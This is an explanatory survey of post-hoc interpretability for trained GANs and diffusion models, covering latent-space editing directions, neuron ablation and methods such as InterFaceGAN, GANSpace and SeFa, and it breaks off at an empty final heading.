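# Explaining trained GANs and diffusion models: latent-space editing and neuron-level analysis

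## How GANs and diffusion models make images, and where researchers look inside

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models are neural networks that produce new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Both start from random numbers, which a GAN turns into an image in a single pass and a diffusion model in many small steps. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training data, and an automatic procedure then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. The trained model can draw a face with glasses or a church behind a tree, but nobody wrote rules for drawing these objects, and the weights aren't labeled with what they do.

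Researchers study how a trained GAN or diffusion model organises image content mostly in two ways. Some look for directions, which are vectors that change the image in one recognisable respect, such as the age of a face, when added to the model's internal numbers. Others look for single neurons that respond to a concept, and switch them off or on to see whether the object vanishes or appears. Both are kinds of post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining a model after training, with its weights frozen. Researchers may read or alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating an image. Methods that build an interpretable component into the network before training, or retrain the network afterwards, are not post-hoc.

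Researchers define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms and "explainability" for post-hoc analyses that clarify its outputs, but it also lists studies of latent space as "post-hoc". *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability more broadly, to include any extraction of what a model has learned that helps explain how and why it produces its outputs. Researchers who study directions and neurons try to explain both mechanisms and outputs by altering the mechanism and looking at the output.

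### Inside a GAN

During training, a GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and scores how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better, and the generator to produce images that score closer to real photographs. After training, researchers usually set the discriminator aside. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, describes the remaining generator as a pretrained feedforward network that takes a vector and produces a realistic image. It gives users no control for showing the same bedroom in evening light or the same face with a smile, and this lack has motivated much of the research.

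Call the input vector z, the latent code, and the generator G. The image is then

x = G(z).

Since the generator is a stack of layers, a researcher can cut the stack at any point. Let h stand for the layers before the cut and f for the layers after it. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r), so that x = G(z) = f(h(z)).

Here r denotes the activations at the cut. In a convolutional generator, r is a block of values, for example 512 channels with an 8 × 8 grid each. Each channel's grid is called a feature map, and its positions correspond roughly to positions in the image. The grids are coarse in early layers and finer in later ones. Researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron, or unit.

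Most GAN experiments of the past several years used StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila published in 2019, or its successor, StyleGAN2. In StyleGAN, the code z, 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, lies in a space called Z. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers converts z into another 512-number vector, w, in a space called W. Each layer of the image-making part then applies its own affine transformation to w (it multiplies w by a matrix and adds a constant vector) to produce style parameters, which set the strength of each channel in that layer. The image-making part starts from a fixed grid of learned values, so z affects the picture only through these style parameters. Separate random noise varies fine detail, such as the position of individual hairs.

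Karras and colleagues argued that W is less entangled than Z, meaning that one attribute can vary with less disturbance to the others. Codes in Z must follow a normal distribution, whatever the training photographs look like. If some combination of attributes is rare in the photographs, the generator has to bend the space to fit that combination into a small region, and moving along a straight line in Z then changes several attributes at once. Vectors in W have no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo some of the bending.

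Researchers can therefore intervene in StyleGAN at several places. Besides Z and W, they can edit W+, in which every layer receives its own copy of w that can be changed separately. They can also edit StyleSpace, or S, the space of StyleGAN2's per-channel style parameters, where a single number can sometimes control a single attribute. The feature maps r come after all of these spaces.

### Inside a diffusion model

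A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To make training examples, engineers take a clean image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Lakhani and colleagues give the process as a sequence of T steps, in which step t adds noise of variance βₜ, a small number fixed in advance. The steps need not run one after another, because a single formula leads straight to any of them:

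xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

ᾱₜ, the product of the factors αₛ = 1 − βₛ over all steps s up to t, measures how much of the image's signal remains at step t. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, the mixture contains the image at half strength and the noise at about 0.87 of full strength. At the last step, the mixture is almost entirely noise.

The network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the average squared error,

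L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²,

over images, steps and draws of noise. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture underneath, since rearranging the mixing formula gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ.

Some models predict the clean image directly, and Lakhani and colleagues note that the two choices are equivalent after a change of variables.

To generate a picture, the model begins with pure noise x_T and works backwards. At each step it computes

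xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜη,

which subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise η, of size σₜ. The same network runs again on what comes out. A full run takes anything from tens to many hundreds of passes. A popular variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), needs fewer steps and in its usual setting leaves out the fresh noise. For a given prompt the starting noise x_T then fixes the final image, much as z does in a GAN. That is convenient for experiments: a researcher can run the model twice from the same noise, once untouched and once with an intervention, and put down any difference between the pictures to the intervention.

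The earlier diffusion models use a U-Net as the denoising network, a convolutional design first developed to segment biomedical images. Its encoder shrinks the grid in stages while the number of channels grows, and its decoder enlarges the grid again. Skip connections carry fine detail from each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage. The bottleneck is between the encoder and decoder, where the grid is smallest, and Lakhani and colleagues describe it as the most compressed and abstract state of the image. Its activations, known as h-space, became the best-known site for editing in diffusion models. However, much information bypasses the bottleneck and reaches the output through the skip connections.

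A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. For each position in the image, the U-Net's cross-attention layers compute a set of weights over these vectors and pass on the weighted mixture, so one region can draw mainly on "dog" and another on "beach". Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them.

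Noising and denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, therefore add an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image to a small grid and a decoder network that restores it. All the noising and denoising happens on this grid, and the decoder turns the final result into pixels.

Newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Peebles and Xie introduced the diffusion transformer (DiT) in 2023. A DiT cuts the compressed grid into patches, represents each patch as a long vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, and researchers call the running total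 the residual stream. Lin and colleagues report that language models, which share this additive design, build their output through cumulative updates across layers. Because the stream keeps the same width from the first block to the last, a diffusion transformer has no narrow bottleneck. A researcher who wants an equivalent of h-space must therefore choose which blocks and tokens to use.

In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 switched to a transformer and adopted rectified flow, a related training method. In rectified flow, the noisy input lies on a straight line between image and noise, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the direction along that line, ε − x₀. Sampling still runs the network repeatedly to move from noise towards an image, so the same kinds of experiment remain possible.

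### The leading generators and the ones researchers study

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a well-documented example of current practice. A vision-language model with frozen weights encodes the prompt. An autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, so a 2,048 × 2,048 image becomes a 128 × 128 grid. A multimodal diffusion transformer then does the denoising, processing text and image tokens together. The team's account of the field leaves out GANs and goes from latent diffusion models to diffusion transformers, then to systems that, like its own, use a vision-language model to encode the prompt.

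It is unclear whether the top-ranked image models still use diffusion, because they come from OpenAI, which no longer publishes their design. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with entries up to September 2026, ranks 165 models by votes between pairs of images and puts OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first. Models in OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x series were also ahead on another ranking, Design Arena, in November, according to EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026). In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described that model's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image as a sequence in which each piece depends on the pieces before it, and explicitly contrasted it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. For Images 2.0, released in April 2026, the company declined to say whether it used diffusion, autoregression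 or a hybrid, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the architecture either.

Outside researchers need a model's weights to read or alter its activations, and access through a website is not enough. The highest-ranked model with downloadable weights on the Artificial Analysis list, Qwen-Image-2.1, is 18th. The models that interpretability researchers have studied most rank far lower. Stable Diffusion XL is 161st, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is last, with a rating of 455 compared with 1,195 for the leader.

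Lakhani and colleagues measured how much the research relies on those older designs. They searched four databases and an AI research assistant, Elicit, between 20 and 28 March 2025 and retrieved 1,489 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 176 papers in full and kept 64. Following citations added 17 more, for a total of 81. Latent space analysis was the largest theme with 35 studies, ahead of data attribution (tracing an image back to training examples or to words in the prompt) with 16. Thirty-five studies used Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and only four used a diffusion transformer.

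The review's total depends on how authors describe their work. Elicit found nine papers that the database searches had missed, six of them because they used other forms of "interpret" when the search string required "interpretab". The review could miss papers described purely as image editing for the same reason. Not all 35 latent-space studies leave the weights frozen. Concept Sliders, for example, trains small additions to the weights for each attribute. The review is still the best available count of the field up to early 2025, but it doesn't cover later work on transformers.

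### Three meanings of "latent space"

In GAN research, "latent space" usually means the space of input codes or one of StyleGAN's later versions of it. Diffusion researchers use the term for at least three different things, and Lakhani and colleagues give each its own letter.

| Letter in the review | What the numbers are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The noisy images xₜ, from pure noise to finished picture | 256 × 256 pixels with 3 colour values each |
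| Z | The compressed latents zₜ on which a latent diffusion model works | 64 × 64 positions with 4 values each in Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| H | The activations inside the denoising network at each step | 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 channels at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

X and Z hold the network's input and output. A pixel-based model denoises in X, while a latent diffusion model denoises in Z and converts to pixels only at the end. H consists of activations inside the network. Adding a vector to a noisy image changes the network's input, whereas adding one to the activations changes how the network processes that input. Two papers can therefore use the phrase "direction in latent space" for quite different edits.

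The review also uses these letters differently from older work. StyleGAN's Z contains random codes that don't spatially resemble a picture, while the review's Z contains small grids that do. The review's H includes the activations of every U-Net layer, but most of the editing literature uses h-space for the bottleneck activations alone. The narrower meaning is more useful because experiments at the bottleneck provide little evidence about the other layers.

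### Adding a vector and forcing a value

Nearly all the experiments on directions and neurons come down to two operations. To use a direction, a researcher picks a vector and adds a multiple of it, either to the latent code or to the activations:

x′ = G(z + αn) or x′ = f(r + αv).

The vector n or v determines what changes in the image, and the number α determines how much it changes. If n corresponds to smiling, a positive α should widen the smile and a negative α should remove it, while the rest of the face should stay the same.

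To test a neuron, a researcher sets coordinate u of r to a chosen value c and lets the remaining layers f finish the image. Setting c to zero is called ablation, and setting it to a high value is called insertion. If the unit is a whole channel, the change can cover the whole feature map or only a region, such as the part of the image containing a tree. Zhou compares such units to switches for adding and removing objects.

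The operations have more in common than the different words suggest. A neuron is itself a direction, namely the one that runs along its own coordinate axis. Write eᵤ for the vector with a 1 in place u and zeros elsewhere. Forcing coordinate u to the value c is the same as replacing r by

r + (c − rᵤ)eᵤ.

Forcing a unit to a fixed value changes its activation by different amounts for different images, whereas a directional edit adds the same vector for every image. Suppose a layer has three units and one image gives the activations (2, 0.5, 3). Ablating the third unit sets it to 0, a change of −3. For another image with activations (1, 4, 0.2), the same ablation changes the third unit by only −0.2. A directional edit that adds −3 to the third unit would take it to −2.8 for the second image, a value the unit may never take in normal operation.

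An edit to the latent code is also, further along, an edit to the activations. Zhou gives the simplest case. If the step from code to activation is affine, h(z) = Az + b, then

h(z + αn) = Az + b + αAn = r + αAn.

The edit adds the same vector αAn whatever the starting code. In StyleGAN, this holds exactly for the step from w to the style parameters. It no longer holds deeper in the network because of nonlinear layers, so the same direction in the code can shift the activations differently for each image. This is one reason an edit that works well on one face can fail on another.

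A diffusion model runs its network many times to make an image, with a new set of activations rₜ at each step, so the researcher must also choose the steps at which to add the vector or force the value. Because the altered output of one step becomes the input of the next, part of the final change in the image comes from the network's response to an input it would not otherwise have received.

A neuron is only one of countless directions in a network's activation space, so its axis need not carry meaning. It might in a convolutional network, because the nonlinear functions act on each coordinate separately. The network therefore treats the axes differently from other directions, and training could come to use them for separate purposes, though this is not guaranteed. The argument is weak for a transformer's residual stream, because the blocks read from the stream and write to it through full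 matrices. Setting aside normalisation layers, one could rotate all the stream's coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same images. The argument is stronger for the neurons inside each block's feedforward network, which have their own nonlinear functions. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a new set of directions from the activations. Researchers can measure how active each direction is, as they would for a neuron, and can also add it to the activations as a vector.

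## Finding editing directions in GAN latent spaces

To edit an image with G(z + αn), a researcher first needs a vector n that corresponds to something recognisable. The normal distribution of codes in Z is the same in every direction, so it gives no basis for choosing n, and moving along a random direction usually changes several things at once. Supervised methods look for a direction that matches an attribute the researcher has chosen. Unsupervised methods derive a list of directions from the network, and the researcher then works out what each one does.

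Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Besides StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, they used PGGAN (progressive GAN) and BigGAN. PGGAN has a conventional design, in which only the first layer receives the code. BigGAN's later layers also receive the code, and it generates images in any of the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection.

### Fitting a boundary between labelled faces

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN, the supervised method that several later papers use as a comparison. They assumed that for any yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates the codes whose images have the attribute from the codes whose images lack it. To find the boundary for each attribute in PGGAN, they took four steps:

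1. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes of 512 numbers. PGGAN rarely draws glasses, so a smaller sample would have contained too few faces wearing them.
2. They scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using a neural network trained on labelled photographs of celebrities.
3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. Scores for in-between cases, such as middle-aged people, are unreliable.
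4. They fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two groups of points, to 70% of these codes and kept the rest for testing.

The editing direction n is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary. The inner product n·z then gives a code's distance from the boundary, with a sign that depends on the side. Shen and colleagues modelled the attribute's score as proportional to this distance:

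s(z) = λ n·z, with λ > 0.

Since n·(z + αn) = n·z + α, adding αn to any code should raise the score by λα, whatever face it starts from.

The boundaries classified the test codes with these accuracies:

| Codes tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 with clear-cut scores | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 random codes | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

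The first row makes the method look more accurate than it is because it leaves out every doubtful face. In the second row, some of the errors probably come from the scoring network, which has to label a middle-aged face as either young or old. The result for glasses is the hardest to judge because glasses are rare in PGGAN's output, so a rule that always predicted "no glasses" would also be right most of the time.

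A boundary can classify codes correctly without giving a usable edit, so Shen and colleagues also moved codes along each direction n and inspected the resulting faces. All five edits worked in both directions. The pose edit turned heads smoothly, even though its boundary had been fitted only to the labels "left" and "right", and it reached angles that are rare in the training photographs. They also labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand and found a direction that repaired some of the flaws.

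When an edit moved a code more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. The generator practically never received such codes in training. For a random code z, n·z follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary.

A linear boundary in the latent space works better for some properties than for others. Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, tried to separate good from bad bird images made by DiverGAN, a text-to-image GAN. A linear boundary in the latent space classified 75.8% of test codes correctly, compared with 97.5% for one fitted to features from an image-recognition network. They had only 300 training examples, so more data might narrow the gap.

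### Correcting for entangled attributes

In PGGAN, age, gender and glasses were entangled. Shen and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is n₁·n₂ for vectors of length 1. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The cosine was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. Pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to everything else, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.04. Shen and colleagues attributed the pattern partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

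Under the linear model, the cosine also predicts how strongly two attributes correlate in the generated faces. If s₁ = λ₁ n₁·z and s₂ = λ₂ n₂·z, and z is standard normal, the covariance of the two scores is λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂). Their standard deviations are λ₁ and λ₂, so their correlation is n₁·n₂, the cosine. In the 500,000 generated faces, the three correlations were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. Each is slightly below the corresponding cosine, so the linear model is a good approximation.

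To change one attribute without the other, Shen and colleagues subtracted from n₁ the part that runs along n₂:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

Take a latent space with only two dimensions, and let n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so

n₁′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48).

The inner product of n₁′ with n₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so a step along n₁′ leaves the second score unchanged. But the edit is weaker, because a step of length 1 along n₁′ raises n₁·z by only 0.8, compared with 1 along n₁. For age and gender in PGGAN, where the cosine is 0.49, the edit would be about 13% weaker.

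Editing along the corrected direction made faces older without making them more male. The researchers also held two attributes fixed at once. They added glasses without changing age or gender by subtracting from the glasses direction its projection onto the plane containing the age and gender directions.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *InterFaceGAN*, an expanded version of the work, that the correction can't separate attributes that share the same subspace. They expect this to be rare in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

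The correction also failed in StyleGAN's W. Edits in W worked better over long distances than edits in Z, but moving along the age direction in W also added glasses. The age and glasses directions were already almost perpendicular, so the projection was close to zero and subtracting it made little difference. The link between angle and correlation depends on codes following a standard normal distribution. Since codes in W don't follow one, perpendicular directions there don't guarantee that two attributes will vary independently.

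### Finding directions from samples and weights

InterFaceGAN finds directions only for attributes that someone has chosen in advance and has a classifier to score. It also treats each attribute as either present or absent, which suits glasses better than hairstyles.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, dispensed with labels by using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a cloud of points and finds the direction in which it spreads most, then the perpendicular direction in which it spreads most, and so on. For StyleGAN, the researchers drew a million codes z, passed them through the mapping network and ran PCA on the resulting vectors w. This took about two minutes. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

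w′ = w + Vx,

where each entry of x works as a slider for one component.

BigGAN has no W space, and PCA on z would be pointless because z varies equally in all directions. Härkönen and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the activations of BigGAN's first linear layer. To turn each component k into a direction in z, they recorded the activations' coordinate xⱼ along that component for every sampled code zⱼ, then fitted the vector uₖ that minimises Σⱼ ‖uₖxⱼ − zⱼ‖². They used uₖ as the editing direction.

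A test on a StyleGAN2 model of cats showed that the components differ from random directions. When the researchers fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while its colour and surroundings changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance stayed the same. Randomising the coordinates along eight randomly chosen directions changed almost nothing, and fixing them preserved almost nothing. In every model they examined, only about the first 20 components produced large changes in layout and viewpoint.

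Many components still mixed attributes. In StyleGAN2's face model, the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Feeding the shifted w to only the first three layers gave a much purer rotation. Another component changed hair colour when the researchers applied it only to layers 7 and 8. Some side effects remained even when edits were limited to certain layers. Making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, notes that such layer-wise edits can also add variety to the generated data.

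Even sampling is unnecessary in SeFa (semantic factorisation), which Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced. SeFa uses only the weights of the layer that receives the code and takes less than a second. As explained earlier, an edit shifts the output of an affine layer, y = Az + b, by αAn. Shen and Zhou looked for the direction that makes this change as large as possible:

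maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1.

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives AᵀAn = λn. The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The eigenvalue λ equals ‖An‖², so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes y the most.

For example, let A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Then AᵀA = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], which has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The leading direction is (1, 1)/√2, which A maps to (3, 3)/√2, a vector of length 3. The second direction, (1, −1)/√2, keeps its length of 1. A step along the first direction therefore changes the layer's output three times as much as an equal step along the second.

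In StyleGAN, the matrix A turns w into style parameters, and Shen and Zhou could stack the matrices of several layers to analyse them together. For cars, the leading directions rotated the vehicle in the earliest layers, changed its shape in the middle layers, and changed its colour in the last layers.

Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a large change in y will mean anything to a person, so Shen and Zhou ran a user study with ten annotators. They took the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five models (anime faces, cats, cars, churches and street scenes). Adding up the results for the five models gives:

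| Layers | Directions tested | Obvious change | Meaningful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 250 | 61 | 60 |
| 2–5 | 250 | 120 | 93 |
| 6 and later | 250 | 220 | 170 |

The paper's caption labels the last two counts the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, since that would mean annotators found a meaningful change in many directions that produced no obvious change. On the more plausible reading, the annotators found 323 of the 750 directions (43%) meaningful. In the earliest layers, few directions had a visible effect, but nearly all of those that did were meaningful. The weakest result came from the last layers of the street-scene model, where 36 directions caused an obvious change but only 15 caused a meaningful one.

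Shen and Zhou then compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN. They edited 2,000 faces along each direction and used a network to score the results. InterFaceGAN's directions raised the scores by 0.53 for pose, 0.59 for gender and 0.50 for age, compared with 0.51, 0.55 and 0.34 for SeFa's. SeFa's directions were more entangled. Its gender direction also raised the age score by 0.46, while InterFaceGAN's raised it by 0.20.

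SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. The closest was its gender direction, which raised the glasses score by only 0.09. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses being too small a variation to rank high in a search for large changes. InterFaceGAN uses labels, but even its glasses direction raised the gender score (by 0.37) more than the glasses score (by 0.24). SeFa did find directions for hairstyle, hair colour and brightness, for which classifiers are hard to obtain.

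SeFa and GANSpace are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Zhang and Schomaker argue that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, and on DiverGAN they got almost identical directions from SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA. For a single linear layer, SeFa and GANSpace find the same directions. If z is standard normal, the activations y = Az + b have covariance AAᵀ, so their principal components are the vectors Anₖ, where nₖ are SeFa's directions. GANSpace's regression back to the input then recovers a multiple of nₖ.

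The argument doesn't apply to StyleGAN, where GANSpace is based on how the codes w are distributed and SeFa on how the next layer amplifies them. Their results on StyleGAN did differ in Shen and Zhou's study. When users were asked which edit changed an attribute more adequately, they chose SeFa 59% of the time and GANSpace 41%.

SeFa's directions are always perpendicular to one another, as are the PCA components that GANSpace uses in W. This limits both methods, because the directions for different attributes need not be perpendicular. InterFaceGAN's directions for age and gender in PGGAN were only about 61 degrees apart, so no set of perpendicular directions could contain both.

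### Training a second network to tell directions apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, started from the idea that a good direction should have an effect nobody could confuse with another's. They learned K directions d₁, …, d_K together with a second network, the reconstructor, while the generator's weights stayed fixed. At each training step, they picked a random code z, a direction number k and a shift ε between −6 and 6. The reconstructor received the two images

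G(z) and G(z + εdₖ)

and had to work out both k and ε. Training adjusted the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce the error, which consisted of a classification term for k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε.

Without further constraints, the directions grew very long. A huge shift makes almost every code produce the same image, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko therefore fixed the length of each direction at 1. The term for ε also helps, because the reconstructor can't estimate the size of a shift if all shifts produce the same image. In some experiments, Voynov and Babenko also made the directions perpendicular, but the method doesn't require it. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) gives the lack of this requirement as the reason for choosing the method.

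Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, then judged each direction on ten random images. A direction counted as interpretable if it worked consistently across the images and changed a single, easily understood factor. The shares were:

| Generator trained on | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
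| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The learned directions were much easier to interpret than random ones for digits and anime faces. For celebrity faces they were no easier, although the reconstructor identified learned directions with 90% accuracy and random ones with only 60%. Directions that a network can easily tell apart are therefore not always easier for people to interpret. In BigGAN, the coordinate axes were almost as good as the learned directions, but most of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture.

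BigGAN also yielded a direction that turned the background white and left the object unchanged, which few people would have thought to look for. Voynov and Babenko used it to create training images with the object already outlined, then trained a U-Net on them to find the main object in real photographs. The U-Net's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that used only category labels.

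Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, compared changes in activations where Voynov and Babenko had compared images. With h again standing for the layers before a cut, the effect of direction k on code zᵢ is

Δᵢᵏ = h(zᵢ + αdₖ) − h(zᵢ).

Their contrastive training objective rewards cosine similarity between Δᵢᵏ and Δⱼᵏ, the effects of one direction on two different codes, and penalises cosine similarity between the effects of different directions. The aim is for each direction to have the same effect on every image and a different effect from the other directions.

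In one experiment, 32 directions trained on a single BigGAN category, a songbird called the bulbul, were applied to other categories. The zoom direction also enlarged a trench coat. A direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

In a study with 100 online participants, the paper reports that about 80% of the directions were meaningful, but this figure counts every answer other than "no". Participants answered "yes" for an average of 14.4 of the 32 directions, or 45%. On StyleGAN2, the average smile score fell from 0.74 to 0.11 with LatentCLR, 0.05 with GANSpace and 0.50 with SeFa. However, step sizes aren't directly comparable between methods, and some of the difference may come from the settings.

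### Naming the directions

All four unsupervised methods return numbered, unnamed vectors, so a person has to move the slider, look at a sample of images and decide what each one changes. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface for this, where users choose a component and a range of layers and type in a name.

The name a person gives an editing direction is a guess about how it will change images they haven't seen. GANSpace labelled one direction in a StyleGAN face model "makeup", but it had little or no effect on male faces. Its "wrinkles" direction aged adults but did almost nothing to children. In BigGAN, a direction that made images bluer looked like winter in some categories and night in others. "Bluer" is the safer name, but it is less useful to someone editing a picture.

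Voynov and Babenko asked their assessors whether a direction's effect was consistent and whether it changed a single factor. These questions are a basic test of whether a direction should be given a name. A supervised method avoids the problem of naming directions because it takes the name from the classifier, but the classifier's mistakes then affect the direction too.

*ContraCLIP* (2022) lets the user choose what an editing direction should mean before training, without a classifier for each attribute. The user writes a pair of contrasting sentences, and training looks for a path through latent space along which the images shift from matching one sentence toward matching the other. The method shares the main limitation of supervised approaches, which is that the user has to know what to ask for.

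### Straight lines and curved paths

The methods above mostly assume that one fixed vector works everywhere in the latent space, but there were early signs that the space is less regular. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the preprint that introduced StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues noted that images along a straight line between two codes can contain features that neither end has. They proposed measuring this by cutting the line into short segments and adding up how different the neighbouring images look.

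The editing direction can also vary with the current position in latent space, instead of being the same n everywhere. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, compared straight and curved paths in BigGAN for brightness, shifts and zoom, and got similar results overall. For zoom, the straight path enlarged the image less than intended but gave more realistic results. They suggested that a straight path limits how far an edit can move from images the generator handles well.

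According to *ContraCLIP*, WarpedGANSpace defines landscapes over the latent space, each with hills at learned points and matching hollows at the opposite points. Each editing path follows the slope of one landscape. Training shapes the landscapes so that a second network can easily distinguish the images along different paths, much as in Voynov and Babenko's method.

The most careful comparison comes from Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*. They worked in the W space of StyleGAN2 and described an edit as a differential equation. A straight path solves dw/dt = n, with n constant. For a curved path, they replaced n with a small neural network v that reads the current position:

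dw/dt = v(w)/‖v(w)‖.

Dividing by the length keeps the speed at 1, so curved and straight paths of the same duration are equally long. An attribute classifier guided the training, and a two-part objective rewarded changing the chosen attribute and leaving the others unchanged.

Khrulkov and colleagues also trained a straight path with the same objective. Without this control, curved paths might look better than InterFaceGAN's straight ones only because InterFaceGAN doesn't train its directions to avoid side effects.

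The researchers first compared curved and straight paths on two collections of computer-rendered scenes, one showing a robot arm holding objects. Because the scenes' creators had set every attribute, the researchers could measure both the intended change and all the side effects. Curved paths controlled each attribute while disturbing the others only moderately. Straight paths either failed from some starting points or caused more side effects.

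Next they trained on photographs of faces and outdoor scenes, and 21 people compared pairs of edits, giving about 1,000 answers for each collection. The table shows the curved path's lead in percentage points:

| Question | Faces, against InterFaceGAN | Faces, against trained straight path | Scenes, against InterFaceGAN | Scenes, against trained straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which changed the attribute better? | +34 | +10 | +47 | +48 |
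| Which preserved the original better? | +4 | +5 | −20 | +31 |

The one negative figure has a simple explanation: InterFaceGAN often failed to change the scenes visibly, which preserves the original very well.

On faces, the curved path's lead shrank from 34 points over InterFaceGAN to 10 over a straight path trained with the same objective, so much of the advantage over InterFaceGAN probably came from the objective rather than the curve. On scenes, the lead was just as large over the trained straight path, which is good evidence that the curve itself helped. When the target was lush vegetation, straight edits tended to make the picture greener, while curved ones added grass and trees.

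Khrulkov and colleagues concluded that attributes affecting the whole image need curved paths, while local ones such as a smile or bushy eyebrows don't. They put grey hair in the first group because the edit also aged the face. To test the idea, they estimated how far each attribute's learned path departed from a straight line and compared this with the improvement people saw, finding a rank correlation of about 0.41. The human evaluation covered only 13 face attributes, so a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, and the list of attributes that need curves is tentative.

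Whether a path is straight also depends on the latent space. The mapping network from Z to W is nonlinear, so a straight line in one space generally corresponds to a curve in the other. An attribute that follows a curve in W might follow a straight line under a different parameterization of the same generator. Straight lines are good enough for moderate, local edits to faces, but that result doesn't carry over to scenes.

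### What a consistent edit establishes

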